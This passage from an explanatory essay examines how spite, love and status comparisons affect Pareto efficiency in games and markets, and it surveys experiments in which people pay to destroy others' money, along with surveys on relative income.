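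One can still force the game into the required form. Suppose a suspect who stays silent gets 9 minus twice the other's payoff, and one who confesses gets 6 minus twice the other's payoff. These formulas reproduce the whole table. For example, if only Ana confesses, she gets 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 and Ben gets 9 − 2 × 4 = 1. But the suspects now appear to hate each other as intensely as Hatfield and McCoy, and the formulas violate boundedness in the same way. Ray and Vohra show that capping the payoffs can restore coherence, but only by introducing a jump that violates continuity. By their theorem, every way of rewriting a game with an inefficient equilibrium breaks at least one of the assumptions.

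Hatred can create a prisoner's dilemma when people can act on it. Suppose Ana can sabotage Ben's boiler, which reduces his comfort by 1 and hers by 0.1. With spite weights of 0.5, this raises her payoff by about 0.53, whatever Ben does. He has the same reason to sabotage hers. If both do it, each loses 1.1 in comfort and ends up with a payoff of about 0.27, compared with 1 if neither had. The theorem excludes this case because Ana's action changes Ben's comfort directly. It also excludes preferences about what other people do, which are the source of Sen's conflict between liberty and the Pareto criterion.

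Ray and Vohra are interested in their result mainly because it shows that ill will about other people's happiness, if it stays within the limits of coherence, does not by itself produce familiar failures such as overfishing. They do not claim that games of love and hate are common.

### Efficient but miserable

An efficient equilibrium can still be bad. If Ana and Ben loved each other with a weight of 0.5 instead of hating each other, they would choose the same dial settings and have the same comfort of 1.5, but their payoffs would be 3 each instead of 1. Both equilibria are efficient. To call the equilibrium with hatred worse, we have to treat payoffs as amounts of satisfaction that we can compare across different preferences, and the Pareto criterion doesn't include such comparisons.

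The outcome can also be very unequal. Suppose Ana's flat is damp, so her comfort can never exceed 1, while Ben's reaches 4. With spite weights of 0.5, her payoff is about −1.3 and his is about 4.7. This outcome is efficient because the only way to raise Ana's payoff is to make Ben less comfortable.

Hatred also makes some strange arrangements efficient. In the original example, if somebody forced Ben to keep his dial at 0, his payoff would drop to 0.5 and Ana's would rise to 1.25. Any other settings that made one of them better off would make the other worse off, so this is efficient too, though it isn't an equilibrium. But Ray and Vohra show that with love, only one set of payoffs is efficient, and it is the best possible for everyone.

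### Strong feelings on one side

Boundedness excludes some cases that seem harmless. If Ana hates Ben with a weight of 2 and he is almost indifferent to her, the feedback between their utilities does not explode, yet the case fails Ray and Vohra's test. In their 2023 extension of the theorem, Heifetz and colleagues replace coherence with a condition they describe as non-explosive mutual affection. For two people, this condition is ab < 1, which is also the condition for shared gains in the two-person arithmetic.

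For larger groups, the condition covers any change in everyone's payoffs while their actions stay the same. It requires that, for at least one person, the changes in the others' payoffs don't fully account for the change in that person's own. This rules out a general rise or fall in happiness caused only by people's reactions to each other's happiness.

The new condition covers some intense relationships. Suppose a teenager hates her father with a spite weight of 3 and he loves her just as strongly, with a spite weight of −3, so that the product is −9. If she gives up a pleasure worth 1 in order to torment him, his payoff falls by 0.3. His distress makes up for nine tenths of her loss, which leaves her 0.1 worse off, so making herself miserable to hurt him never benefits her. The example is less convincing as psychology, because if the two revised their feelings step by step, each round of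 changes would be nine times larger than the last.

In the extension, each person takes the others' happiness as given and chooses the best action, and in equilibrium everyone is right about the others. Heifetz and colleagues prove that all such equilibria are Pareto-efficient, even when some other combinations of actions have no consistent payoffs, but their proof requires payoffs to vary smoothly. They also find that when feelings simply add to or subtract from a person's own enjoyment, everyone's best action is the one they would choose if they cared about nobody else. In the example of the flats, Ana sets her dial to 0.5 whether she loves Ben, hates him or doesn't care about him.

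Some earlier models seemed to contradict these results. Kenneth Arrow had found inefficient outcomes among people who give each other gifts, and Pearce had found them among people who take turns eating from one cake. Heifetz and colleagues explain that people in these models affect each other through goods as well as feelings. A gift changes what the recipient owns, and when one person eats a slice of cake, the next person can't have it. Cases where people share limited goods therefore need a separate analysis.

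### Markets with many traders

In a large market, no single buyer can noticeably change the prices, so what Ana buys doesn't affect what Ben can afford. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that spite then has no effect on trade if preferences are *separable*, meaning that how a person ranks bundles of goods for themselves doesn't depend on what others have. Ana may hate that Ben owns a car. But if this doesn't affect whether she would rather spend her money on a piano or a bicycle, she will shop exactly like a self-regarding person with the same tastes, and an economist couldn't detect her spite from her purchases alone.

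The result also requires that everyone always wants more for themselves and that firms maximise profits. The second assumption is harder to justify when shareholders dislike each other. If many small shareholders envy a large one, they might vote for lower profits, because each of them would lose little and he would lose a lot.

Even if spite doesn't change what people buy, it can change whether the result is efficient. Economists have two basic theorems about markets with self-regarding traders. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. By the second, a society can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, provided that preferences and technology meet standard conditions. The second theorem matters to people who want both equality and markets because it suggests they can pursue equality without interfering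 with prices.

Dufwenberg and colleagues restore the second theorem by assuming the condition mentioned earlier, usually called *social monotonicity*, that people could divide any increase in resources so that everyone gains. Suppose that Ana has pears but prefers apples, that Ben has apples but prefers pears, and that each cares how satisfied the other is with their fruit. They could swap until each is exactly as satisfied as before, with some fruit left over. Nobody's utility has changed, but by social monotonicity they can divide the remaining fruit so that both gain, so the original allocation wasn't efficient. Under this condition, then, all such swaps have already been made in an efficient allocation, and by the ordinary theorem for self-regarding people, there are prices that support it.

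If Ana and Ben hate each other strongly enough that ab is above 1, no division of the remaining fruit pleases both of them, and it may be efficient to let it rot. Markets can't produce that result, because people who always want more for themselves consume whatever they can afford. The two enemies described earlier would both be better off if everything they own were destroyed, but the market leaves them with their goods, so the first welfare theorem fails. The second fails too, because no redistribution of wealth followed by trade would lead them to destroy everything.

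Social monotonicity allows for mild malice, but an older result by Sidney Winter, which Ray and Vohra report, requires that nobody be malevolent at all. Ray and Vohra note a tension between the two welfare theorems, because a lack of malevolence protects the second while a lack of benevolence tends to help the first, and only self-regarding people lack both.

In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, love makes a market inefficient. Romeo and Juliet each have one unit of spaghetti, and each one's enjoyment is the square root of the amount they eat. Romeo's utility is his own enjoyment plus twice Juliet's utility, and hers is her own enjoyment plus a quarter of his utility. They have no reason to trade, so Romeo's utility is 6 and Juliet's is 2.5. If Romeo ate 0.29 units and Juliet ate 1.71, these would rise to about 6.3 and 2.9. This doesn't happen because people in the market can buy and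 sell but not make gifts. If Romeo and Juliet hated each other instead, the market outcome would be efficient as long as the product of the weights they put on each other's utility was below 1.

### Redistribution from love and from malice

Romeo could give Juliet some of his spaghetti. In 1969, Harold Hochman and James Rodgers used this idea to defend redistribution without appealing to equality. They argued in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* that if the rich care about the poor, transfers from rich to poor can make both groups better off, so the Pareto criterion can support such transfers.

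A numerical example shows why charity may not be enough to restore efficiency. Suppose that a hundred rich people have 10 units each and a hundred poor people have 2. Each rich person's utility is the natural log of their own goods plus half the average log of poor people's goods. A rich person who gives one unit to one poor person loses 0.105 from their own consumption and gains only 0.002 from the improvement in the average, so nobody gives. But if a tax makes every rich person give one unit to a different poor person, each rich person still loses 0.105 but now gains 0.203. The tax is therefore a Pareto improvement. Ray and Vohra cite Winter and Bergstrom for the general point that allowing gifts may not restore efficiency.

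Dufwenberg and colleagues connect this argument to markets. They find that when people care about what others can afford, a competitive equilibrium is efficient at its own prices if and only if no redistribution of income would be a Pareto improvement. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient in this sense exactly when the transfers Hochman and Rodgers describe are available.

Geoffrey Brennan's 1973 paper *Pareto Desirable Redistribution: The Case of Malice and Envy* considers the opposite feelings. The earlier arithmetic shows that when spite is mild enough that the eigenvalue λ is below 1, a Pareto improvement can't reduce anybody's goods. A transfer always takes goods from someone, so no transfer can be a Pareto improvement in this case.

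An envious person can't get around this by offering a bribe. Suppose Ben resents Ana's wealth, and Ana cares only about what she herself has. He might offer to pay her to burn some of her goods, but she will agree only if the payment at least replaces what she burns. She then ends up no poorer, and he has lost the money.

Strong mutual hatred changes the result. In the earlier example with weights of 2 between Ana and Ben and 0.1 elsewhere, the two enemies were glad to give up a unit each while Cleo received a tenth of one. Even if Cleo received both units, each enemy would be 0.8 better off. This transfer is a Pareto improvement, but neither enemy would give Cleo a unit alone, because doing so while the other gave nothing would leave the giver 1.1 worse off. As with the altruistic taxpayers, everyone benefits only if somebody forces both enemies to give.

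### Markets with few traders

Spite can do more damage when traders are few enough to influence prices. Lombardi and Tonin (2018), in *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents*, study small markets in which each trader offers some of what they own and receives a share of the other side's offers in proportion to their own offer. In their first example of spite, two traders own 4 units each of one good, say apples, and two others own 4 pears each. For the apple owners, an apple is worth two thirds of a pear. The pear owners value apples at the square root of the amount they have, so they would give up pears at a very high rate for the first small piece of apple.

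Such a market always has an equilibrium without trade, because an offer achieves nothing if the other side offers nothing. If everyone cared only about their own satisfaction, there would also be an equilibrium with trade. But the apple owners subtract half of each pear owner's satisfaction from their own utility, and this spite leaves only the equilibrium in which nobody offers anything.

All four owners could gain from trade despite the apple owners' spite. Suppose each apple owner exchanged one apple for 0.9 of a pear. Each pear owner would gain 0.1, and each apple owner would gain 0.23 and lose 0.1 through spite. But they can't agree on such an exchange in this market, because each decides separately how much to offer. An apple owner who offers more lowers the price of apples and gives the buyers more to enjoy. Even without spite, each apple owner would sell only about 0.035 apples, to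 avoid lowering the price. Once the spite weight reaches a quarter, the equations rule out any trade in which the two apple owners make equal offers.

In another of Lombardi and Tonin's examples, one apple owner is spiteful only towards the other apple owner. The equations then have a single solution with trade, but it is worse for the spiteful seller than any nearby choice, so he would abandon it. Kindness towards a competitor can also prevent trade. If a seller cares enough about the other seller, he stays out of the market, because any pears he received would come at the other's expense. But trade survives when people are kind to those on the other side of the market, who benefit from larger offers.

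These examples have four traders and don't show how common such breakdowns are. With infinitely many traders, the outcome is the same as in the large markets described above. Lombardi and Tonin leave open whether the outcome gets steadily closer to the large-market one as the number of traders grows.

Auctions give a spiteful person an even more direct way to hurt others. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who is going to lose can raise his bid to just below the winner's, which costs him nothing and takes away most of the winner's gain. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) starts with Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose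 to hurt us". Cellcom had challenged the auction's design in court, arguing that it permitted spiteful bidding, and lost.

The telephone companies may have had a self-regarding reason rather than spite in the sense used here. They compete for customers after the auction, so a rival with less money may be good for profits. Two couples bidding for the same house also have a self-regarding reason to want each other to lose. The effect on the auction is the same whether the motive is spite or self-interest.

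Aradhye and colleagues ask how a seller could prevent such bidding when each bidder puts their own payoff first and hurts others only if doing so doesn't reduce that payoff. They require that nobody lose by taking part and that everybody do best by bidding honestly. They prove that the only way to meet these conditions is to offer the item to the bidders one at a time, in a fixed order and at a price set in advance, until somebody accepts. No bid then affects what anyone else pays, so nobody can use a bid to hurt others.

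The drawback is that the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. Suppose the seller offers it to Ana first, for £50, and she accepts because it is worth £55 to her. Ben values it at £90 but never gets a chance to buy it. If they are the only bidders, a resale at £70 would be a Pareto improvement, because each cares first about their own payoff. A third bidder with the same mild spite would object to the resale, though it would cost him nothing. According to Aradhye and colleagues, if the rule must also treat all bidders alike, or must never sell to one bidder when another has bid more, it can meet all the requirements only by never selling the item.

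## Experiments in which people pay to destroy other people's money

Economists have looked for better evidence of spite than auctions provide, since bidders may have self-interested reasons to hurt a rival. They run experiments in which anonymous participants receive money and can destroy each other's, but don't get any of what they destroy. If destroying money costs them something, a self-interested participant won't do it.

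### How a price becomes a spite weight

Suppose Ben can pay p to destroy one unit of Ana's goods. If his utility is x(Ben) − s · x(Ana), he loses p and gains s, so he will pay if s is greater than p. If he pays 20 pence to destroy £1 of her money, his spite weight s towards her is at least 0.2, and if he refuses, it is at most 0.2. Offering him several prices would narrow the range. If he destroys her money when doing so is free, that shows only that s is above zero.

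If Ben put a constant weight on Ana's money, he would destroy either all of it or none of it. Many participants in experiments destroy only some of the other person's money, which suggests that they mind it less as that person gets poorer. In that case, the price measures how much they minded the last unit they destroyed.

The calculation also assumes that Ben cares only about the two sums of money, but he may enjoy destroying things or feel guilty about it. If f is his enjoyment and g is his guilt, both per unit destroyed, he will pay if s + f is greater than p + g. Guilt makes him look less spiteful than he is, and enjoyment makes him look more so. A boy who loves kicking over sandcastles may not mind other children having them. Unlike a spiteful boy, he wouldn't object to a change that gave them more, so he wouldn't prevent it from being a Pareto improvement.

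### Burning other people's winnings

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (2001), Zizzo and Oswald put 116 people, mostly Warwick University students, into groups of four. Screens separated the players, who first won or lost money in ten rounds of betting. Two members of each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, received 30% more to bet with in each round and a large gift at the end, and everyone knew this. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others had about £6.

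Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at 2p, 5p, 10p or 25p per pound depending on the session. 62.5% of players did so, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because the share who did so was the same among the 106 players who had clearly understood the instructions.

Players destroyed about £5.60 each on average at the three lower prices, and £3.15 at the highest. But the share of players who destroyed any money did not detectably vary with the price. Taken literally, this means that about three fifths of the players had a spite weight of at least 0.25 towards somebody in their group.

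There are reasons not to take it literally. If players had compared their spite weights with the price, we would expect more of them to burn at 2p than at 25p, unless hardly anyone's weight lay between 0.02 and 0.25. Zizzo and Oswald found no such difference, and call this an anomaly that no existing model explains. Burning was also free for any player who expected to lose everything, because the experimenters reset negative balances to zero and paid everyone at least £3. About 30% of the burners ended up below zero, though Zizzo and Oswald found that bankruptcy was just as common among players who burned nothing.

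Players mostly burned the money of the rich. Among the two poorer players in each group, 81% burned at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's, and at least as much of the second richest's as of the third's. Poorer players destroyed roughly one extra unit for each unit others had received as a gift, but much less for each unit won by betting. The favoured players burned betting winnings more heavily. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that the favoured players expected the others to attack them and wanted to hit back. One wrote afterwards that he had known what was coming and so had burned the others' money first.

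In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo reduced the role of such expectations by carrying out only one player's decision, chosen at random after everyone had decided. A player whose decision counted therefore had no attack to retaliate against. Almost half of the players still burned money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) also let players redistribute and steal, and 80% of those who burned or redistributed followed the same pattern, taking most from the richest. Players whom the rules arbitrarily disadvantaged again targeted money that others had received arbitrarily.

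Much of this burning therefore seems to come from resentment of unfair windfalls. A person with that motive has a high spite weight towards someone who is undeservedly ahead, but may have none towards anybody else. Like the envious clerk, he would not object if everybody received the same.

### Removing the excuses

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game to test whether people destroy others' money even when nobody is unfairly ahead. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost. The partners had the same expected earnings and stayed together for eight or ten rounds.

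In one version, students could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed. They destroyed money in 8.5% of these decisions, mostly in the early rounds and in the last one, when the partner could no longer retaliate. In the other version, each student also lost a random amount of their earnings, between nothing and €1.60, so victims usually couldn't tell how much of the loss their partner had caused. Students then destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions. Those who expected to be poorer than their partners were no more destructive than the rest, so envy doesn't explain the result.

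Students in the hidden version destroyed 20.4% of the maximum in total. If they destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions, they destroyed on average only about half of what they could each time, even though destroying the rest would have cost them nothing. Perhaps half was enough to satisfy them. They may also have been cautious, because a loss of more than €1.60 would have revealed what they had done.

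Because destruction was free, the experiment sets no lower limit above zero on the students' spite weights. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann gave two players equal amounts of money, and each decided once whether to pay to reduce the other's. Destruction rose significantly when there was a chance that the other's money would disappear anyway. Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference, since the game had only one round. Abbink and Herrmann explain it by arguing that chance lowers the moral cost of being nasty (g in the formula above).

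A player in these games might still destroy money because he expects his partner to do the same. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, ruled out this motive by asking participants to make a binding choice for the case where their partner had decided not to harm them. The first participants were 795 Slovak university students, who started with €10 each and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of their partner's money. Only 4% of those who decided alone chose to destroy a harmless partner's money.

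The students also decided what to do if the partner was destructive, and what to do without knowing whether the partner was. About 28% chose destruction in these two decisions, calculated from the average that Bauer and colleagues report for all three. So most of the destruction came from students who were retaliating or feared an attack.

Bauer and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 4,243 Slovak adults, selected to match the country's population in age, education, region and size of town. Each had €2 and could pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of a partner's money. When the partner was harmless, 13% destroyed the money, and about 25% destroyed money in the other two decisions. These are the most useful figures for estimating how common spite is, because the sample resembles a whole population and the experiment rules out envy and retaliation as motives.

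Some participants decided in anonymous groups of three. The experimenters picked one member's decision at random and applied it to the whole group, so nobody could tell who was responsible. The share who harmed a harmless partner rose from 4% to 13% among the students and from 13% to 21% among the adults. Among student groups, it was 7% when members sat together and could see each other's choices, and 2% when they had to discuss and decide jointly. In a few groups, most members had privately wanted to destroy money, but 89% of these groups decided against it after talking.

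The table compares the experiments for which both the price and the share are known.

| Experiment | Participants | Price per unit destroyed | Situation | Share choosing destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 116, mostly students | 0.02 to 0.25 | Half the players had unearned gifts | 62.5% of players |
| Abbink and Sadrieh | 40 students across both versions | 0 | Partner could see the destruction | 8.5% of decisions |
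| | | 0 | Chance partly hid the destruction | 39.4% of decisions |
| Bauer and colleagues | 795 students | 0.1 | Harmless partner, deciding alone | 4% of participants |
| | | 0.1 | Harmless partner, hidden in a group | 13% of participants |
| Bauer and colleagues | 4,243 adults | 0.2 | Harmless partner, deciding alone | 13% of participants |
| | | 0.2 | Harmless partner, hidden in a group | 21% of participants |

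If guilt keeps some people from acting on their spite, the hidden versions may be a better guide to how many would object to a Pareto improvement. A person feels guilty about his own actions, and most improvements in other people's lives require none from him. Someone who wouldn't break his neighbour's new car may still wish the neighbour had never bought it, and that wish counts under the Pareto criterion.

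### Does resentment add up?

Experiments with two players can't show whether people mind the total or the average of others' gains, but a pilot study by Bauer and colleagues with 630 Slovak adolescents offers a little evidence. Among those who made choices for a group, destruction was about as common when they faced a single victim as when they faced a group of three. If resentment added up across people, taking money from three people should have been more tempting than taking it from one for the same price. Bauer and colleagues also cite research by Schumacher and others showing that people are generally insensitive to how many others their choices harm.

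These choices were all-or-nothing and involved small sums, so they are a crude test. But if 13% of Slovak adults put a weight of 0.2 on everybody else's total gain, the country would have several hundred thousand such people, and by the earlier arithmetic six are enough to rule out shared gains in goods.

### Boredom, cues and context

Participants whose only decision is whether to destroy money may destroy some just to do something, or because they think the experimenter expects it. Bauer and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with another 3,349 adults, who could either help or harm a passive partner. Participants destroyed less than in the standard game. The researchers think this version may give a more accurate picture, and they advise caution about the high rates in experiments where people can only do harm. The 13% figure is therefore probably too high for people who decide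 alone. Deciding in a group still increased destruction when participants could also help.

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, participants destroyed money in 29% of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible amount. Because the 29% is a share of decisions, not people, a similar figure could result if a third of participants always destroyed money and the rest never did, or if every participant did so a third of the time.

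The average also combines games with very different rates of destruction. Participants chose destruction in 60% of decisions in vendetta games, where two players take turns paying to steal from each other. The rate was 34% in joy-of-destruction games and 23% in money-burning games, where players may start with unequal amounts. It was 25% in a small set of studies where people mostly chose how much a passive partner would get. Many of these last choices come close to vetoing a Pareto improvement in goods, because the chooser gained nothing by leaving the partner with less.

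Karakostas and colleagues looked for factors that explain the differences. In money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, having to pay reduced how often people destroyed money by about six percentage points, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. The studies charged in such different ways that Karakostas and colleagues couldn't test whether a higher price reduces destruction further. Distributing the money fairly reduced destruction by about nine points. Karakostas and colleagues found little evidence that people who were arbitrarily worse off destroyed more, although the players in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment had clearly resented the gifts.

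Published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones, so a preference among journals for shocking results is a weak objection to this research. The objection that people are nastier in the artificial conditions of a laboratory is also weak, because field experiments found more destruction than laboratory ones. Karakostas and colleagues concede that boredom may explain some destruction in the simplest games, but they add that it can't explain why destruction varies so much between versions of the same game, and that Sadrieh and Schröder still observed antisocial behaviour in an experiment designed to control for boredom.

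### Punishing people who cooperate

In public goods games with punishment, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, and can then pay to reduce each other's earnings. They usually punish those who contributed little. But Abbink and Sadrieh also note a good deal of "perverse punishment", in which selfish players punish generous ones. Economists now call this antisocial punishment, and the best-known study of it is by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008).

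The price of such punishment may not be a spite weight, even though these players pay to hurt people who have just helped them. Bauer and colleagues point out that some players in the 2008 study harmed others because they expected those others to punish them. Karakostas and colleagues left out games with only one round of punishment because the motives were too hard to separate. A player who punishes an average contributor may be spiteful, or he may hope to get a larger contribution next time. When players could punish each other back, they reduced someone's earnings in 14% of decisions, the lowest rate of any type of game in the meta-analysis.

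Spite can also ruin cooperation when nobody can punish. Bauer and colleagues, citing Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade (2008), note that this can happen even where selfish people could cooperate. Suppose that Ana and Ben get 5 each if both work on a joint project. Anyone who stays out gets 4 whatever the other does, and anyone who works alone gets nothing. If Ana is self-regarding and expects Ben to work, she does best by joining him. With a spite weight s, joining gives her a utility of 5 − 5s, while staying out gives her 4 because Ben gets nothing. She will stay out if her weight is above 0.2, a threshold that 13% of the Slovak adults reached.

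### How many people are spiteful?

Zizzo and Oswald compared their results with three earlier attempts to sort people into altruistic, self-regarding and spiteful types and count them. From each set of types, they calculated the largest share of people who could burn money. The maximum was 7% for Offerman and colleagues, 34.5% for Andreoni and Miller, and 86% for Levine. Since 62.5% of Zizzo and Oswald's players burned money, only Levine's types could fit the result.

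The range is so wide partly because the same person may be kind in one situation and nasty in another. In Levine's model, how much a player cares about others depends on how altruistic or spiteful he thinks they are. A player who burns an undeserved gift might contribute generously to a common fund. Abbink and Sadrieh raise this possibility but say they can't tell from their experiment whether the same people do both.

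There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that roughly one in twenty-five to one in eight people who decide alone and know that a stranger is harmless will pay a tenth or a fifth of the damage to hurt that stranger. If nobody can trace the decision to them, the share rises to between one in eight and one in five. The share also depends on the target. When Bauer and colleagues gave their students a chance to destroy a donation to their own university, no more than 2% took it in any version.

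Psychologists have studied hostility differently, by asking people whether they enjoy cruelty. Questionnaires on sadism include statements such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment", which few people could innocently agree with. But some questionnaires also include statements like "Watching a fist-fight excites me", which a boxing fan could accept without wishing either boxer harm.

One experiment tested whether such answers predict behaviour. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that 71 participants chose between killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets and enduring pain. Nineteen people (26.8%) chose to kill the bugs, and they had the highest average scores for sadistic impulses. The experimenters had secretly ensured that no bugs were harmed.

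The result doesn't show that a quarter of people are sadists, because all four tasks were unpleasant and someone may prefer killing bugs to cleaning toilets without enjoying it. Cruelty to insects is also weak evidence of ill will towards people. Even a sadist may not have a high spite weight, because he wants others to suffer but may not care how much they own. For example, he would object to a new painkiller but might not object to a general pay rise.

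### Small stakes and rare extremes

Someone who pays 20 cents to destroy €1 might not pay €2,000 to destroy €10,000. Zizzo and Oswald doubt that larger sums would make much difference, because raising the stakes has not changed behaviour much in the ultimatum game. In that game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. But people who reject a low offer are reacting to somebody who has treated them badly, so the game is weak evidence of how much they would pay to hurt a harmless stranger.

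The experiments may instead understate spite between real enemies, because laboratory partners are strangers with no grievances over things like a broken marriage or taken land. The vendetta games, which come closest to a quarrel with a history, have the highest rate of destruction. We can therefore infer little about how a divorced couple feel about each other from a spite weight of 0.2 towards an anonymous partner.

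These experiments also cannot identify people with extreme preferences. The highest price in the table is 0.25, so somebody with a spite weight of 0.3 and somebody with a weight of 1,000 would have made the same choices. Average weights don't identify them either. For example, the average is zero for a group of ten thousand people with a mildly altruistic weight of −0.1 and one person with a weight of 1,000.

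Very rare types could also be missing from even the largest samples. Suppose the 24,086 participants in the meta-analysis had been a random sample of humanity, and experimenters had tested each one for a lexical hatred of other people's gains and found no cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, this would rule out only frequencies above about one in 8,000. A single lexical misanthrope is enough for a veto, and a country of 60 million could still contain 7,500 of them.

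## Income comparisons and status

People who would never pay to destroy a stranger's money may still feel poorer when their neighbours get richer. Suppose a woman is content with her small car until everyone else on her street buys a bigger one. She wishes her neighbours no harm, and she would feel just as dissatisfied if she had moved to a street where people already had bigger cars. But if she would rather her neighbours had kept their old cars, her utility falls when theirs rises.

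### Competing for rank

A good is positional if its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what other people have. The term comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1976 that such goods matter more as countries grow richer. A university degree is partly positional, because it helps its holder less in the job market when every other applicant has one. A painkiller works just as well however many other people take it, so it isn't positional.

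Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo care only about whether they have the highest, middle or lowest income. Nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down, so no change in the ranking is a Pareto improvement. Doubling everyone's income isn't one either, because it leaves the ranking the same.

People can escape this trap if they care about different rankings. If Ana leads the running club but only cares about chess, and Ben leads the chess club but only cares about running, both would gain by swapping places. Pareto improvements are also possible if people care about money as well as rank, because a pay rise that leaves the order unchanged benefits whoever gets it and harms nobody. Another million pounds for the richest person is then always a Pareto improvement, because she can't overtake anyone, while a pay rise for the poorest person may not be, because he might overtake somebody.

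### Comparing oneself with the average

The arithmetic is different if people compare their income with the average. Let each person's utility be

u = own income − k × average income,

where k measures how much the comparison matters. It works much like a spite weight on the average gain, but it doesn't require ill will. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo earn £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, and each gets a rise of £10,000. The average rises from £30,000 to £40,000. In thousands, their utilities change as follows.

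| | Income | Utility if k = 0.5 | Utility if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 → 30 | 5 → 10 | −10 → −10 |
| Ben | 30 → 40 | 15 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Cleo | 40 → 50 | 25 → 30 | 10 → 10 |

With k at 0.5, the higher average cancels half of each person's rise, but all three are still better off. With k at 1, it cancels the whole rise. Each person's utility is then their income minus the average, and these differences always add up to zero, so no change in incomes can be a Pareto improvement.

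When k is 0.5, how people divide the gains also matters. Nobody is worse off as long as each person's income rises by at least half the average rise. If Cleo gets £24,000 of the same £30,000 and Ana and Ben get £3,000 each, Ana and Ben are worse off, although they have more money than before.

### Choosing between two worlds

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Money would buy the same amount in both worlds. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

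People can prefer the first world without valuing rank above everything else. The first world gives a utility of 50 − 25k and the second 100 − 200k, so the first is better for anyone whose k is above about 0.29. Someone with a k of 0.3 would choose the first world and still keep 70% of the benefit when everybody's income rises equally.

The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed things that weren't in the question. Someone who imagines earning half of what everyone else earns may picture a failed career, or being outbid on every house, even if the question holds prices fixed.

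The answers depended on what people were comparing. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey, and vacation time was the least positional. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional. A cure for malaria is therefore a better candidate for a Pareto improvement than a general increase in attractiveness.

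Harvard Magazine reports that Hemenway doubts people would be happier if cosmetic surgery made everyone better-looking, since they want to look better than others. The magazine compares this to a treadmill on which everyone runs at the same rate and nobody gets ahead. He and Solnick wonder whether it is ever possible to help someone without hurting others. It is possible if k is below 1. This competition also creates an opportunity for a Pareto improvement. If Ana and Ben each spend £5,000 on surgery just to keep up with the other, both would be better off if neither had it, although their surgeons would lose the fees.

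The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that such competition often causes others large economic losses as well as bad feelings. For example, if every other applicant for a job wears an expensive suit, a man in a cheap one may be turned down, so he has a self-interested reason to mind what the others wear. Frank proposes a remedy modelled on pollution charges.

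### Neighbours' earnings

Most of the other evidence comes from happiness surveys. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer (2005) used interviews in which 8,944 American adults living in couples rated their happiness from 1 to 7, and matched their answers to average local earnings. At the same income, people were less happy where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same fall in happiness as an equal cut in one's own income. Taken literally, this puts k close to 1, so growth that raised everyone's income by the same amount would make nobody happier.

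Other researchers have not consistently found the same pattern. *Where the streets have no name* examines how happiness relates to local incomes in the United States at two geographical scales. It finds that other people's incomes have no effect at either scale after controlling for a person's own income. It also reports that people are much more likely to compare themselves with family, friends, coworkers and people their own age than with people on their street. If so, looking at neighbours' earnings is a poor way to test whether people make comparisons.

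Neighbours' incomes can also affect happiness for reasons other than comparison. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) lists public goods, the cost of living and expectations about one's own future income. Rich neighbours may pay for better schools but also drive up rents. Their success may also be a good sign for one's own prospects. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this last effect to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where a driver is at first pleased to see the next lane move because his own may soon follow. As the paper's title suggests, the net effect depends on distance. A net effect of zero could mean that people don't compare incomes, or that the benefits of having rich neighbours offset the harm from comparison.

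### What happens when salaries become public

An experiment at the University of California avoids some of these problems, because it changed what people knew about their colleagues' pay without changing anyone's pay. In 2008, a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. In *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed randomly chosen employees at three campuses about the website and surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

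The analysis covered 6,411 people. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. The email did not raise satisfaction among those paid above the median. These figures are averages for everyone sent the email, including many who never visited the site. The effect on those who did visit could be up to 3.6 times as large. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, but the respondents who had received the email resembled the other respondents in age, pay and length of service.

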